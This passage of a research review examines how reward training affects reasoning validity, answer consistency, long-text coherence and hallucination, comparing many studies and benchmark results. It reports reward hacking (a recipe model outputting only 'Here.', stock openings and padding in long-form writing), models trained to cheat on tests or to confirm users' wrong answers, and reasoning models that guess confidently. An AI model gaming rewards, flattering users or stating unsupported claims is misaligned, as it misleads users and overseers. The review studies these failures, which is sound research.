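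The model often reached the right answers to these problems through incoherent or wrong steps. The parameter changes that would make these correct answers more likely also had little in common with the changes for other problems, so progress on those problems didn't carry over. This fits the idea that rewarding a trace that reached the right answer by luck reinforces something specific to that trace. The researchers think the cause is how the model represents the problems, because neither adding variants of them nor training on easier problems first fixed it.

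Reasoning can also get worse while answers improve. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that a score for reliable reasoning on tasks that combine images and text peaked at 51.2% early in training with a final-answer reward, then fell to 47.4%.

### Rewarding the steps themselves

A process reward scores the intermediate reasoning steps, usually with a trained model as the judge. These scores give the model more feedback during training than a single score at the end, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such judges can be biased and easier to exploit than a check of the answer. FSPO applies a process reward to factual claims by checking each reasoning sentence against evidence. Other methods check the logic or the calculations.

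*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compares process and final-answer rewards using the same small model and dataset as Samineni and colleagues. The process reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The table gives accuracy on the full test set of 1,319 problems and reasoning quality on a sample of 45.

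| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 56% | 79% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% process, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

The process reward raised accuracy by ten points more than the final-answer reward did. In Palandye and colleagues' results, the process-only model had the fewest valid traces, although they conclude that the process reward made the steps more valid. Its traces were also the longest, and they often repeated steps or contradicted themselves. The reward compares calculations with the reference one at a time, so a trace can be rewarded for correct calculations that don't form an argument.

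A small weight on the final answer seems to have prevented this, but the evidence is weak. Each result comes from a single training run, and the difference between 22% and 40% is eight traces. The process-only model also matched the fewest reference steps, which is odd because its reward measured those matches.

The final-answer reward lowered validity from 56% to 40% here, whereas Samineni and colleagues found that traces became more coherent. The results may differ partly because they counted only traces with right answers, while a trace in this sample could be valid or invalid whether or not its answer was right.

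Ding and colleagues tried a reward for the share of correct steps before the first error. The model learned to write down only the steps it was confident about, which left gaps in its reasoning. Their main method, FAPO, still checks the final answer but also uses a 4B model trained to find the first faulty step. A right answer gets a reward of 1 if the reasoning is sound and 0 if it is flawed, and a wrong answer gets −1. Like an abstention in *TruthRL*, a right answer with flawed reasoning has a positive advantage while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and a negative one once sound solutions are more common. The model can therefore learn from these flawed solutions early in training and is steered away from them later.

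FAPO raised the 32B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 to 42.4%, from 38.9% with a final-answer reward. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1%, but on GPQA it fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%. The model that measured these shares had also labelled the training data for the fault-finder, so the two may miss the same errors. In a small manual check across three tests, people also found fewer flawed answers with FAPO, 9 of 60 right answers compared with 15 of 60 from the ordinary model.

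Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem, with requirements such as an explicit check that a divisor isn't zero. A small reward model used the scheme to score the whole solution from 0 to 10. They compared this reward with a final-answer reward, using the same base model and training settings. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound solution among 1,024 samples rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Across four maths tests, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Minor slips that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and more detailed.

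This is the largest improvement in reasoning among these experiments, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, scored the solutions used to train the reward model and judged the final results. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90) and no bias towards the model trained with their method. They did not test whether Gemini's scores would have worked as well without the marking schemes.

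### Letting a proof checker give the reward

A formal proof checker avoids the weaknesses of an LLM judge because it accepts a proof only if every inference follows. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the checker Lean 4 to train models on logic problems. Each problem gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. For example, a problem might ask whether Voss owns a microscope, given that Voss is a botanist and every botanist owns one.

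1. A language model translates the facts, rules and statement into Lean's formal language.
2. The model in training writes three separate lines of reasoning. One tries to prove the statement, one tries to prove its negation, and one considers whether the facts are insufficient.
3. Lean checks the two proofs.
4. Each line of reasoning gets its own score, based on whether its conclusion is right, whether its proof passes and whether it agrees with the final answer. The resulting advantage applies only to the tokens in that line of reasoning.
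5. The whole response also gets an ordinary score for the final answer and the format.

A bad proof can therefore become less likely even if its final answer is right. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on six sets of logic problems.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, original problems | 80.7% |
| Untrained, problems translated into Lean | 90.0% |
| GRPO with random rewards | 91.9% |
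| GRPO with a reward for the final answer and format | 92.7% |
| GRPO with separate rewards for each line of reasoning | 93.7% |
| The same, plus repair of failed proofs during the test | 96.5% |

The separate rewards improved on ordinary GRPO by only one point. Most of the total gain came from translating the problems and from letting the model revise failed proofs after seeing Lean's error messages. Random rewards produced about 70% as much gain as ordinary GRPO, so even the gain from ordinary GRPO is weak evidence for the value of the reward. Accuracy fell to 72.8% when the researchers swapped the scores of the proof and the disproof, so it did matter that each score reached the right part of the response.

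These figures measure final answers, not the soundness of the reasoning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also report that the share of proofs that passed rose from 42.3% to 76.4% as the model repaired them during the test, but they don't compare first attempts before and after training, which would show whether the reward itself made the proofs sounder. Lean also doesn't check whether the translation is faithful. If the formal version said that only some botanists own a microscope, Lean would correctly reject the proof that Voss owns one, and the model would lose points for sound reasoning about the original problem.

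## Experiments on consistency across answers and coherence of long texts

A model can reason soundly about one wording of a problem and still fail on another, so tests of consistency compare several answers. Tests of long prose have to measure how thousands of words fit together. Few experiments in either area isolate the effect of the reward.

### The same problem in three wordings

In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made three paraphrases of each of 100 competition maths problems, keeping the numbers and the answer the same. Each model had 16 tries at each paraphrase, and a paraphrase counted as solved if at least one try was right. The last column gives the share of each model's solved problems that it solved in only one or two of the three paraphrases.

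| Model | Stage | Solved in all three wordings | Solved in at least one | Solved in only some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 26% | 53% | 51% |
| | SFT | 58% | 75% | 23% |
| | Final | 84% | 89% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 33% | 55% | 40% |
| | SFT | 65% | 81% | 20% |
| | Final | 87% | 90% | 3% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Base | 5% | 22% | 77% |
| | SFT | 21% | 46% | 54% |
| | Final (GRPO) | 20% | 45% | 56% |

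None of these changes can be credited to reward training, because the final Qwen3-4B and 8B models learned by distillation. They first imitated larger models' answers, then trained on the larger models' token probabilities for text the small models had written. The larger models had gone through reward training and may have passed on some of its effects, but the table can't show how much.

The final DeepSeek model, which had reward training with GRPO, did no better than the SFT model. But the researchers trained that SFT model themselves, on different examples from DeepSeek's, and the table doesn't include the model to which DeepSeek applied GRPO. If that model solved 10% of the problems in all three wordings, GRPO doubled its score, but if it solved 30%, GRPO lowered it. The comparison shows only that one training recipe with GRPO did as well as a different recipe without it.

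The last column also depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try, whatever the wording. It will solve a given paraphrase within 16 tries 81% of the time, but all three only 54% of the time. Of the problems it solves in at least one wording, 46% would therefore count as solved in only some wordings. At a 30% chance per try, that share drops to 1%. Much of the improvement in the Qwen3 rows could therefore come from the models getting better at maths.

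Li and colleagues also gave each model the original wording of each problem 48 times. The most common answer made up 20% of the base Qwen3-4B's responses, 37% after SFT and 70% for the final model. For DeepSeek, the share was similar for the SFT model (11.4%) and the GRPO model (10.5%), although the SFT model gave about 29 different answers per problem and the GRPO model about 10. Many of the GRPO model's responses probably contained no answer that the scorer could extract, since if 48 responses were split among ten answers, the most common would normally make up well over a tenth of them.

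Longer reasoning, which reward training often encourages, doesn't guarantee consistency either. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, had ten models of that time pick the more coherent of two summaries. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, the models kept their choice only 53–78% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on this figure and made all ten models more likely to rank summaries in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers suspect that the models applied slightly different standards each time they reasoned. The models were only prompted to reason, though, and training them to do so might work better.

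### One trace, five readers

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested a different kind of agreement. They took one model's reasoning trace, removed any explicit statement of the answer, and inserted it into five other models in place of their own reasoning. The questions came from MedCalc-Bench, which asks for a clinical value based on a patient's notes. Two models gave the same answer 25% of the time without a shared trace and up to 66% of the time with one. Some of this agreement was on wrong answers.

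They then trained two small models with GRPO on these medical calculations and compared their traces from before and after.

| Model that wrote the trace | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the five readers | Agreement among the five readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 11% → 18% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12% → 45% | 25% → 44% | 25% → 46% |

After reward training, other models that read Llama's or Qwen's traces agreed on an answer much more often. These readers also became more accurate with Llama's traces, but not with Qwen's. Because this was a controlled before-and-after comparison, the change in agreement can be attributed to reward training, at least for these two small models on one task with 100 test questions. However, the experiment tested how other models use the traces, so the trained model might still contradict itself when a user rewords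 a question.

A trace that leads every reader to the same conclusion may also seem more convincing than it should. In a small survey, 15 researchers in computing and healthcare rated traces for clarity and ease of following. Their ratings tracked agreement among models more closely than accuracy. The survey covered only four sources of traces, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier evidence that people find coherence easier to judge than truth.

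### A reward for answering similar questions alike

Developers can also make consistency part of the reward. *CC-LEARN* (Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) does this with groups of six questions that need the same reasoning. In one question, the model must determine whether *Control Room* and *Meeting Resistance* are both documentaries that involve Iraq, and in a variant, whether *Super Size Me* and *Amy* are both documentaries that involve America. This is a harder test than paraphrasing because the facts change as well as the wording.

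The model in training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, sees only a template with blanks for the films and the country. It writes a short program that has to work for all six questions. The program can look up single facts by asking a second model, which refuses any question that needs more than one step. The reward has three parts:

- 0.2 points for each right answer, but only if at least four of the six are right
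- 0.6 points for making more than one lookup, nothing for one, and −0.6 for none
- −0.1 points for each question on which the second model refuses a lookup.

A program that makes several valid lookups earns 0.6 points whether it gets three questions right or none. A fourth right answer raises the reward to 1.4. For comparison, the researchers trained a second version that got 0.2 points for every right answer, with no minimum, and a third that trained only on the original questions, without the variants.

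The table gives the share of groups in which at least five of the six answers were right. The average covers these three tests and two others.

| Training | ARC-Challenge (science) | StrategyQA | HotpotQA | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 6.8% | 27.2% | 18.2% |
| SFT on 500 good programs | 14.4% | 6.2% | 27.8% | 19.5% |
| Reward, original questions only | 19.4% | 7.0% | 27.6% | 22.2% |
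| Reward for each right answer | 20.8% | 7.0% | 28.0% | 23.0% |
| Reward only if four or more are right | 22.0% | 7.8% | 29.0% | 23.5% |

Reward training helped, but most of the gain appeared even when the model never saw the variants. Requiring four right answers added only half a point on average over rewarding each answer separately, and the margins of error on individual tests are two to four points. Ye and colleagues conclude that the group requirement teaches more general reasoning. Their annotators did prefer programs from the model trained with it in 47% of comparisons, against 30% for the version without it and 23% for SFT, but the accuracy figures are too close to confirm or rule out that conclusion.

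Better lookups made a bigger difference. When a 32B model supplied the facts in both training and testing, the HotpotQA score rose from 29.0% to 42.8% and the StrategyQA score from 7.8% to 15.4%. The same program runs on all six questions, so its reasoning can't vary much between them. Many of the remaining failures must therefore come from wrong facts. The design wouldn't fix a chatbot that reasons from scratch each time someone asks.

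### Consistent and wrong

Apart from the points for lookups, CC-Learn rewards only right answers, so repeating the same mistake across a group earns nothing extra. A reward for agreement alone lacks this safeguard. Suppose a model says that Clara Voss took her doctorate in 1936 half the time, gives the correct year, 1926, 30% of the time, and names various other years the rest of the time. Each answer earns a reward equal to its starting share, so 1936 earns 0.5 points and 1926 earns 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best response to this reward is to say 1936 about 92% of the time and 1926 less than 8% of the time, which makes the model much more consistent but much less accurate. If the shares of 1926 and 1936 had been swapped, accuracy would have risen from 50% to about 92%.

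Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, looked for this effect in models they had deliberately made faulty. They trained some models on maths questions where the user always proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. These models learned to confirm wrong answers too, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18. Other models learned to cheat on tests, to give harmful advice on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad advice, or to rely on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews.

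The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training, none of which needs correct answers. Five train the model to imitate its own outputs, such as its most confident answer out of three or its revision of a first draft. The other two train it to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue in the prompt, by matching either its answers or its internal activations.

| Fault | Share of runs in which the fault shrank, all seven methods | Average change, matching answers | Average change, matching activations |
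|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tests | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Broadly harmful advice | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Misleading patterns | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Agreeing with wrong users | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Consistency training usually reduced cheating but usually increased agreement with users who were wrong. Africa and Mani suggest that the effect depends on how consistent the fault already is. Their models cheated in many different ways, so training them to be consistent tended to reduce the cheating. Agreement with the user nearly always took the same form, praise followed by confirmation, so the training did not remove it.

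A control experiment complicates this explanation. When a model imitated its own most likely answers, with no selection or revision, cheating still fell by 7 points, while agreement with users who were wrong hardly changed. Self-imitation may therefore account for part of the drop in cheating, whereas selecting or revising answers seems to have made the models more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

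The effect also depends on the starting model. Among the Llama models, consistency training raised agreement with users who were wrong by 19.8 points on average in the base versions but left it unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with the two cue-matching methods, but they used ordinary models whose answers were mostly sound without the cue.

These experiments used fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, and artificial faults may behave differently from natural ones. In one case, the researchers chose training answers by their scores from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Cheating fell, but agreement with users who were wrong rose again. In Fein and colleagues' test, the same reward model sometimes favoured users' wrong suggestions.

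### Early rewards for coherent prose

Researchers tried rewarding coherence in prose well before ChatGPT, using much smaller networks. Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, trained a model to write recipes from a title and a list of ingredients. A second network, the "teacher", had learned to represent a recipe differently when its sentences ran in reverse. The basic reward was

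$$\cos\big(f(S'), f(\overrightarrow{S})\big) - \cos\big(f(S'), f(\overleftarrow{S})\big)$$

where $f$ is the teacher's representation, $S'$ is the generated recipe, and $\overrightarrow{S}$ and $\overleftarrow{S}$ are a human-written recipe in forward and reverse order. A recipe thus scored well if it resembled the human one more than it resembled the human one backwards. A version that scored short runs of three to six sentences worked better, because it could credit a good passage in a bad recipe.

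When trained with this reward alone, the model soon learned to exploit it. Its whole recipe for "Chili Grits" was the word "Here." The researchers solved the problem by continuing next-word training alongside the reward. OpenAI later did the same for InstructGPT to keep its test scores from falling.

For the human evaluation, they added a reward for word overlap with the human recipe. Judges preferred the order of steps in the resulting recipes to that of a model without reward training by 45% to 38%, with the rest ties. When the comparison was with a model rewarded only for word overlap, judges preferred the order-rewarded model 40% of the time and the other model 41%. The reward for order helped slightly more on long recipes, but the two models were still almost level on step order (44% to 43%).

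In *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a model to write hotel and restaurant reviews using two rewards. One network scored cohesion, meaning how well each sentence follows the one before, and learned to tell real pairs of neighbouring sentences from mismatched or scrambled ones. The other scored coherence, meaning how well a whole passage continues the text so far. Its negative examples were passages from other reviews and passages with their sentences shuffled. The researchers report improvements over a model trained only on next-word prediction.

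Neither network learned from contradictions. The coherence network also reduced each sentence to the average of its word vectors, so "the room was quiet" and "the room was not quiet" would have nearly the same average. A review that contained both could get a high score because both sentences are about the room.

### Rewards for very long texts

*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) applied reward training to texts of up to 14,000 tokens. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO on real users' writing requests, using three rewards.

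1. **Length.** Another model estimates a suitable range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A text within the range gets 1 point, and a text half as long as the minimum gets 0.5.
2. **Writing.** A reward model gives one score for overall quality, including fluency, coherence and helpfulness.
3. **Format.** The response must contain one section of reasoning followed by one answer, and it loses points for repetition.

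The researchers computed an advantage for each reward separately and averaged the three, so that no reward dominated because of its scale. The main tests were Arena-Write, where an LLM judge compares each text with six other models' texts, and WritingBench, where another model marks texts out of ten. The researchers gave some versions extra pretraining on books, reports and papers before the reward training.

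| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Arena-Write rating | WritingBench score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 964 | 8.08 |
| Rewards, no reasoning before writing | 668 | 8.04 |
| Rewards, with reasoning | 1,221 | 8.12 |
| Extra pretraining, then SFT | 971 | – |
| Extra pretraining, then rewards with reasoning | 1,447 | 8.69 |

On Arena-Write, reward training with reasoning did far better than SFT from the same starting point. On WritingBench the difference was only 0.04. The paper reports a gain of 0.61 over SFT on that test, but this includes the effect of extra pretraining because it compares the last row of the table with the first. Without reasoning, reward training did worse than SFT on both tests. Planning before writing therefore seems to matter a great deal, at least for the Arena-Write judge's scores.

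It is unclear how much of this improvement is in coherence. The writing reward combines coherence with everything else that people like, and the researchers didn't test the three rewards separately. The Arena-Write judge is told to consider relevance and completeness, writing quality, creativity, detail, tone and whether the text is long enough, which the length reward directly trains. Its instructions don't mention contradictions. WritingBench uses criteria specific to each request and reports separate results for style, format and length, but not for coherence. The Arena-Write judge is Qwen2.5-72B, which the researchers also used to build the writing reward model, so the two may share some preferences. GPT-4.1 and human annotators also tended to prefer the trained model's texts to those of other leading models, but they too judged overall quality.

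The model also learned to begin occasionally with stock phrases such as "Early morning", which reliably scored well. Wu and colleagues say these openings made texts seem more coherent without adding substance to the story. At other times, the model filled space with slightly altered copies of earlier passages or inserted sophisticated terms that added nothing. Stronger checks for repetition reduced these problems but didn't eliminate them.

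### Contradictions and plot errors

Such tests can miss inconsistencies within a story, as one of the paper's own sample texts shows. The model was asked for a very frightening ghost story with clear logic, and its reasoning included a plan to check for logical inconsistencies. The narrator remembers their mother rocking them to sleep and humming lullabies in childhood, but a paragraph later the reader learns that she died giving birth to the narrator. Both can be true only if the memories are of her ghost. The rocking chair also moves from the living room to the nursery without explanation.

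A single story can't show whether reward training makes such errors more or less common, and there is little direct evidence on this question. Wu and colleagues did not count contradictions before and after training. A general preference score is a poor substitute for that count because a reader may enjoy a story without noticing that it contradicts itself.

Length would complicate even a direct count of contradictions. A text of 40 sentences contains 780 pairs of sentences that could contradict each other, and one of 400 sentences contains 79,800. If every pair were equally likely to conflict, the longer text would have about a hundred times as many contradictions. A model that had learned to write longer texts could then produce more contradictions even if each pair of sentences had become less likely to conflict. A fair test would compare texts of equal length from the same model trained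 with and without the writing reward, and have people or a checker look for contradictions across the whole text.

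## What released models show

Most of these experiments used small models and changed one part of the training. Released models are much larger, and their developers combine several kinds of reward training with other methods. Tests of released models are therefore good evidence of how accurate those models are, but weak evidence of what reward training contributed.

### Reasoning models and their counterparts

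Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two reasoning models with closely related models that don't write out long workings, using six sets of requests for long factual answers. On average, the hallucination rate, here the share of claims that evidence didn't support, was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, than for Qwen-2.5-32B. The researchers suspect that this is because developers had mainly rewarded performance in maths and code and had often overlooked factual accuracy.

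In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on short questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They grouped the models by how their developers had trained them and compared each with the closest available model without reasoning. The table gives the share of correct answers for most of the pairs, with the reasoning model second.

| Reasoning training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
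|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then rewards | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8%, 28.5% | 76.8%, 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B with reasoning off, then on | 5.8%, 6.7% | 61.1%, 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-9B, GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5%, 4.5% | 48.2%, 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base, GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4%, 9.0% | 68.1%, 70.8% |
| Rewards only | MiMo-7B-Base, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9%, 1.8% | 45.4%, 15.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, DeepMath-Zero | 5.3%, 5.9% | 54.5%, 34.4% |
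| | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7%, 5.9% | 64.1%, 58.5% |
| Distillation only | Llama-3.1-8B, distilled Llama 8B | 7.2%, 3.9% | 63.2%, 47.2% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B, distilled Llama 70B | 21.9%, 16.9% | 74.1%, 75.2% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B, distilled Qwen 32B | 9.7%, 7.4% | 64.1%, 63.0% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by reward training generally reduces hallucination, while distillation alone or reward training alone increases it. But they measured only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention. For example, if V3 abstained on 10% of the SimpleQA questions and R1 on 2%, R1 would have given more right answers than V3 and also more wrong ones (69.5% of all questions, compared with 66.2%).

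R1 may have done better than V3 here but worse on long answers because it recalls more facts but is also more likely to state doubtful ones. That would raise its score on a test that counts only right answers and lower it on one that counts unsupported claims. R1 also did worse than V3 on all three tests in Li and Ng's comparison, so which model does better depends on the test.

The evidence that the full pipeline helps is fairly thin. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model, but Yao and colleagues compared R1 with the version of V3 that had been through its own later training, because the base model was too expensive to run. The two Qwen3-32B results come from the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, so they measure the effect of reasoning while answering, not of training. GLM-4-9B isn't the starting point for its reasoning counterpart either. Only the larger GLM pair compares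 a base model with the finished reasoning model, and there the gains were 0.6 and 2.7 points. Qwen3-32B also graded every answer, including its own.

The comparisons for reward training alone are cleaner, because each reasoning model appears next to its actual starting point. Even so, a fall of 30 points on TriviaQA probably doesn't mean that MiMo forgot that many facts. Yao and colleagues looked at how much training had changed the models' parameters and found that forgetting couldn't fully explain the errors. They describe two other problems:

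- **Flaw repetition.** The model tries what look like different approaches but keeps following the same mistaken idea, sometimes in an endless loop.
- **Think-answer mismatch.** The model's final answer doesn't match its reasoning.

The second problem makes models less coherent and also less accurate. The full-pipeline models had both problems less often. Their activations also better indicated whether an answer was likely to be right, while the other two groups had lost some of this information.

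Starting reward training without SFT doesn't always do harm, though. When Yang, Zang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, rewarding right answers to factual questions, its TriviaQA score rose. The models in Yao and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, had trained mainly on maths and similar problems. So what developers reward may matter more than whether SFT comes first.

### OpenAI's o3 and its successors

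OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of a reasoning model that hallucinated more than its predecessor. OpenAI tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini on PersonQA, its own set of questions about people, and published the results in the models' system card in April 2025.

| Model | Right | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

Both columns seem to be percentages of all questions. If so, o1 neither answered correctly nor hallucinated on 37% of them, and o3 on only 8%. Of the questions they didn't answer correctly, o1 would have given wrong answers to 30%, o3 to 80% and o4-mini to 75%. OpenAI similarly wrote that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims as well as more false ones, but that the cause needed more research.

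Yao and colleagues cite o3 as evidence that reasoning models may hallucinate more, but o3 and o1 are both reasoning models that OpenAI trained with rewards. Comparing them shows that two reward-trained models can differ greatly in how often they guess, but not that reward training causes the guessing.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, however, it reported that the reasoning version's responses were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. The model could search the web during this test, so the figure doesn't show how much it knew without looking things up. Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results are more informative about guessing. In those results, GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often than o4-mini did.

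### What OpenAI reported for GPT-6

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 12.2%. These scores probably measure how often each model made misleading claims about its own capabilities, rather than how often it got other facts wrong. The post describes no other evaluation of hallucination, and it says Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it could do, which is about the ratio between the two scores.

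The scores also changed after publication. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's post first gave Astra's rate as 4.2%, and that OpenAI later changed it to 2% and then back to 4.2%. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test set-up. That is plausible, but a few points is a lot when the rate is 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gives hardly any details of the benchmark, not even the number of questions.

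OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists seven main points about the launch, including cybersecurity, resistance to manipulation and monitoring. None is about factual accuracy, so outside tests are more useful for this question.

### How often leading models guess

*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers to 92% of the AA-Omniscience questions that it didn't answer correctly. OpenAI's figure for the same model is 12.2%, mostly because the two tests measure different things.

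Since October 2026, Artificial Analysis has used a harder set of 3,000 questions. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) cover the new versions of the main models, and its leaderboard adds accuracy and net scores for some of them. The effort level, shown in brackets, controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Figures with an asterisk are estimates calculated from the published figures.

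| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Right minus wrong, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22%* | 69%* | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65%* | 17%* | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59%* | 5%* | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | under 50%* | 2–4%* | 4% | 46 or less* |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | second only to Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 59% | – |
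| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | – | – | 55% | – |

These are all strong models, but they differ widely in how often they guess. When Gemini 4 Argon doesn't have the right answer, it almost always abstains or gives a partly correct one. GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong answer more than half the time, even though the test's instructions favour abstaining.

The models that guess more also tend to get more questions right, so the gap in wrong answers is smaller than the gap in rates might suggest. If GPT-6.2 Astra got 68% of the questions right, as Fable 5.1 did, its 59% rate would mean wrong answers to about 19% of all questions. Still, Carbon gives about 13 right answers for every wrong one, compared with about four for Opus 5.5 and about three for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is better than Carbon if the only goal is to get as many right answers as possible, but Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than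 about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

A low rate alone is not evidence that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the leaderboard for Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, but it is a tiny model that can't know much about law or medicine. Argon is a different case, but it also gets fewer than half of the questions right.

Memorised test questions probably don't explain the differences. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models the average score on the two groups differed by only 0.2 points.

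### Guessing can change quickly

The tendency to guess can also change a lot from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis measured it at 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by four points. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 59%, but Artificial Analysis had changed the questions by then, so this doesn't show that guessing has increased.

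Google's models changed even more. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro led the first AA-Omniscience ranking. It answered 53% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 88%. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower. Gemini 4 Argon followed in September, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the model's improvement in overall ability to fewer hallucinations.

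The best net score was 13 in November 2025, when only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Carbon scored 54 a year later on harder questions, so the real improvement is larger than the 41-point difference.

Scoring may have encouraged some of this. Kalai and colleagues argued that the main benchmarks reward guessing, and at least one prominent ranking now penalises it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% of the firm's overall index and a low hallucination rate at 5%. With these weights, a guess raises the overall score of a model with Carbon's results only if the guess is more than about 58% likely to be right. Whether developers changed their training in response is unknown.

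### Too many changes at once

Two released models never differ only in their rewards, so these results don't show that Google found a better reward than OpenAI. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Its safety overview says the alignment improvements ranged from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Any of these could have contributed to the fall from 92% to 51%. For example, a better base model answers more questions correctly, and new SFT examples could train it to answer "I don't know" before it receives any reward.

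The models also differ in size. The Decoder notes that larger models tend to be more accurate on AA-Omniscience, and most leading developers don't publish their models' sizes. A leaderboard entry may also cover more than one model. The Claude entries include a "fallback", which means another Claude model can answer when the first one refuses.

Effort settings are easier to assess because they change how long a model reasons but not its training. They seem to matter little near the top of the range. Artificial Analysis reports that Fable 5.1 got 68% right at maximum effort and 67% one level down. On the older questions, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. Effort is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between the Gemini models and the others, although the firm's figures don't show how each model's rate of guessing changes with effort.

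Instructions and tools can matter much more. A model may abstain when a test tells it to but still guess in ordinary conversation. A model may also guess freely from memory but do well when it has documents to consult. On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments based on source documents, work containing a material hallucination gets no credit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result so far, with more than twice the pass rate of Claude Fable 5.2. The assignments also test legal reasoning and whether the work meets every requirement, so the pass rate doesn't measure accuracy alone. But it does show that a rate of 59% on questions from memory is a poor predictor of how well a model will work from source documents.

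Developers could separate some of these effects by testing their models after each stage of training and publishing all the results. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. Outside researchers can run these tests themselves only when a developer releases the intermediate versions, as the Allen Institute for AI did with Tülu 3.
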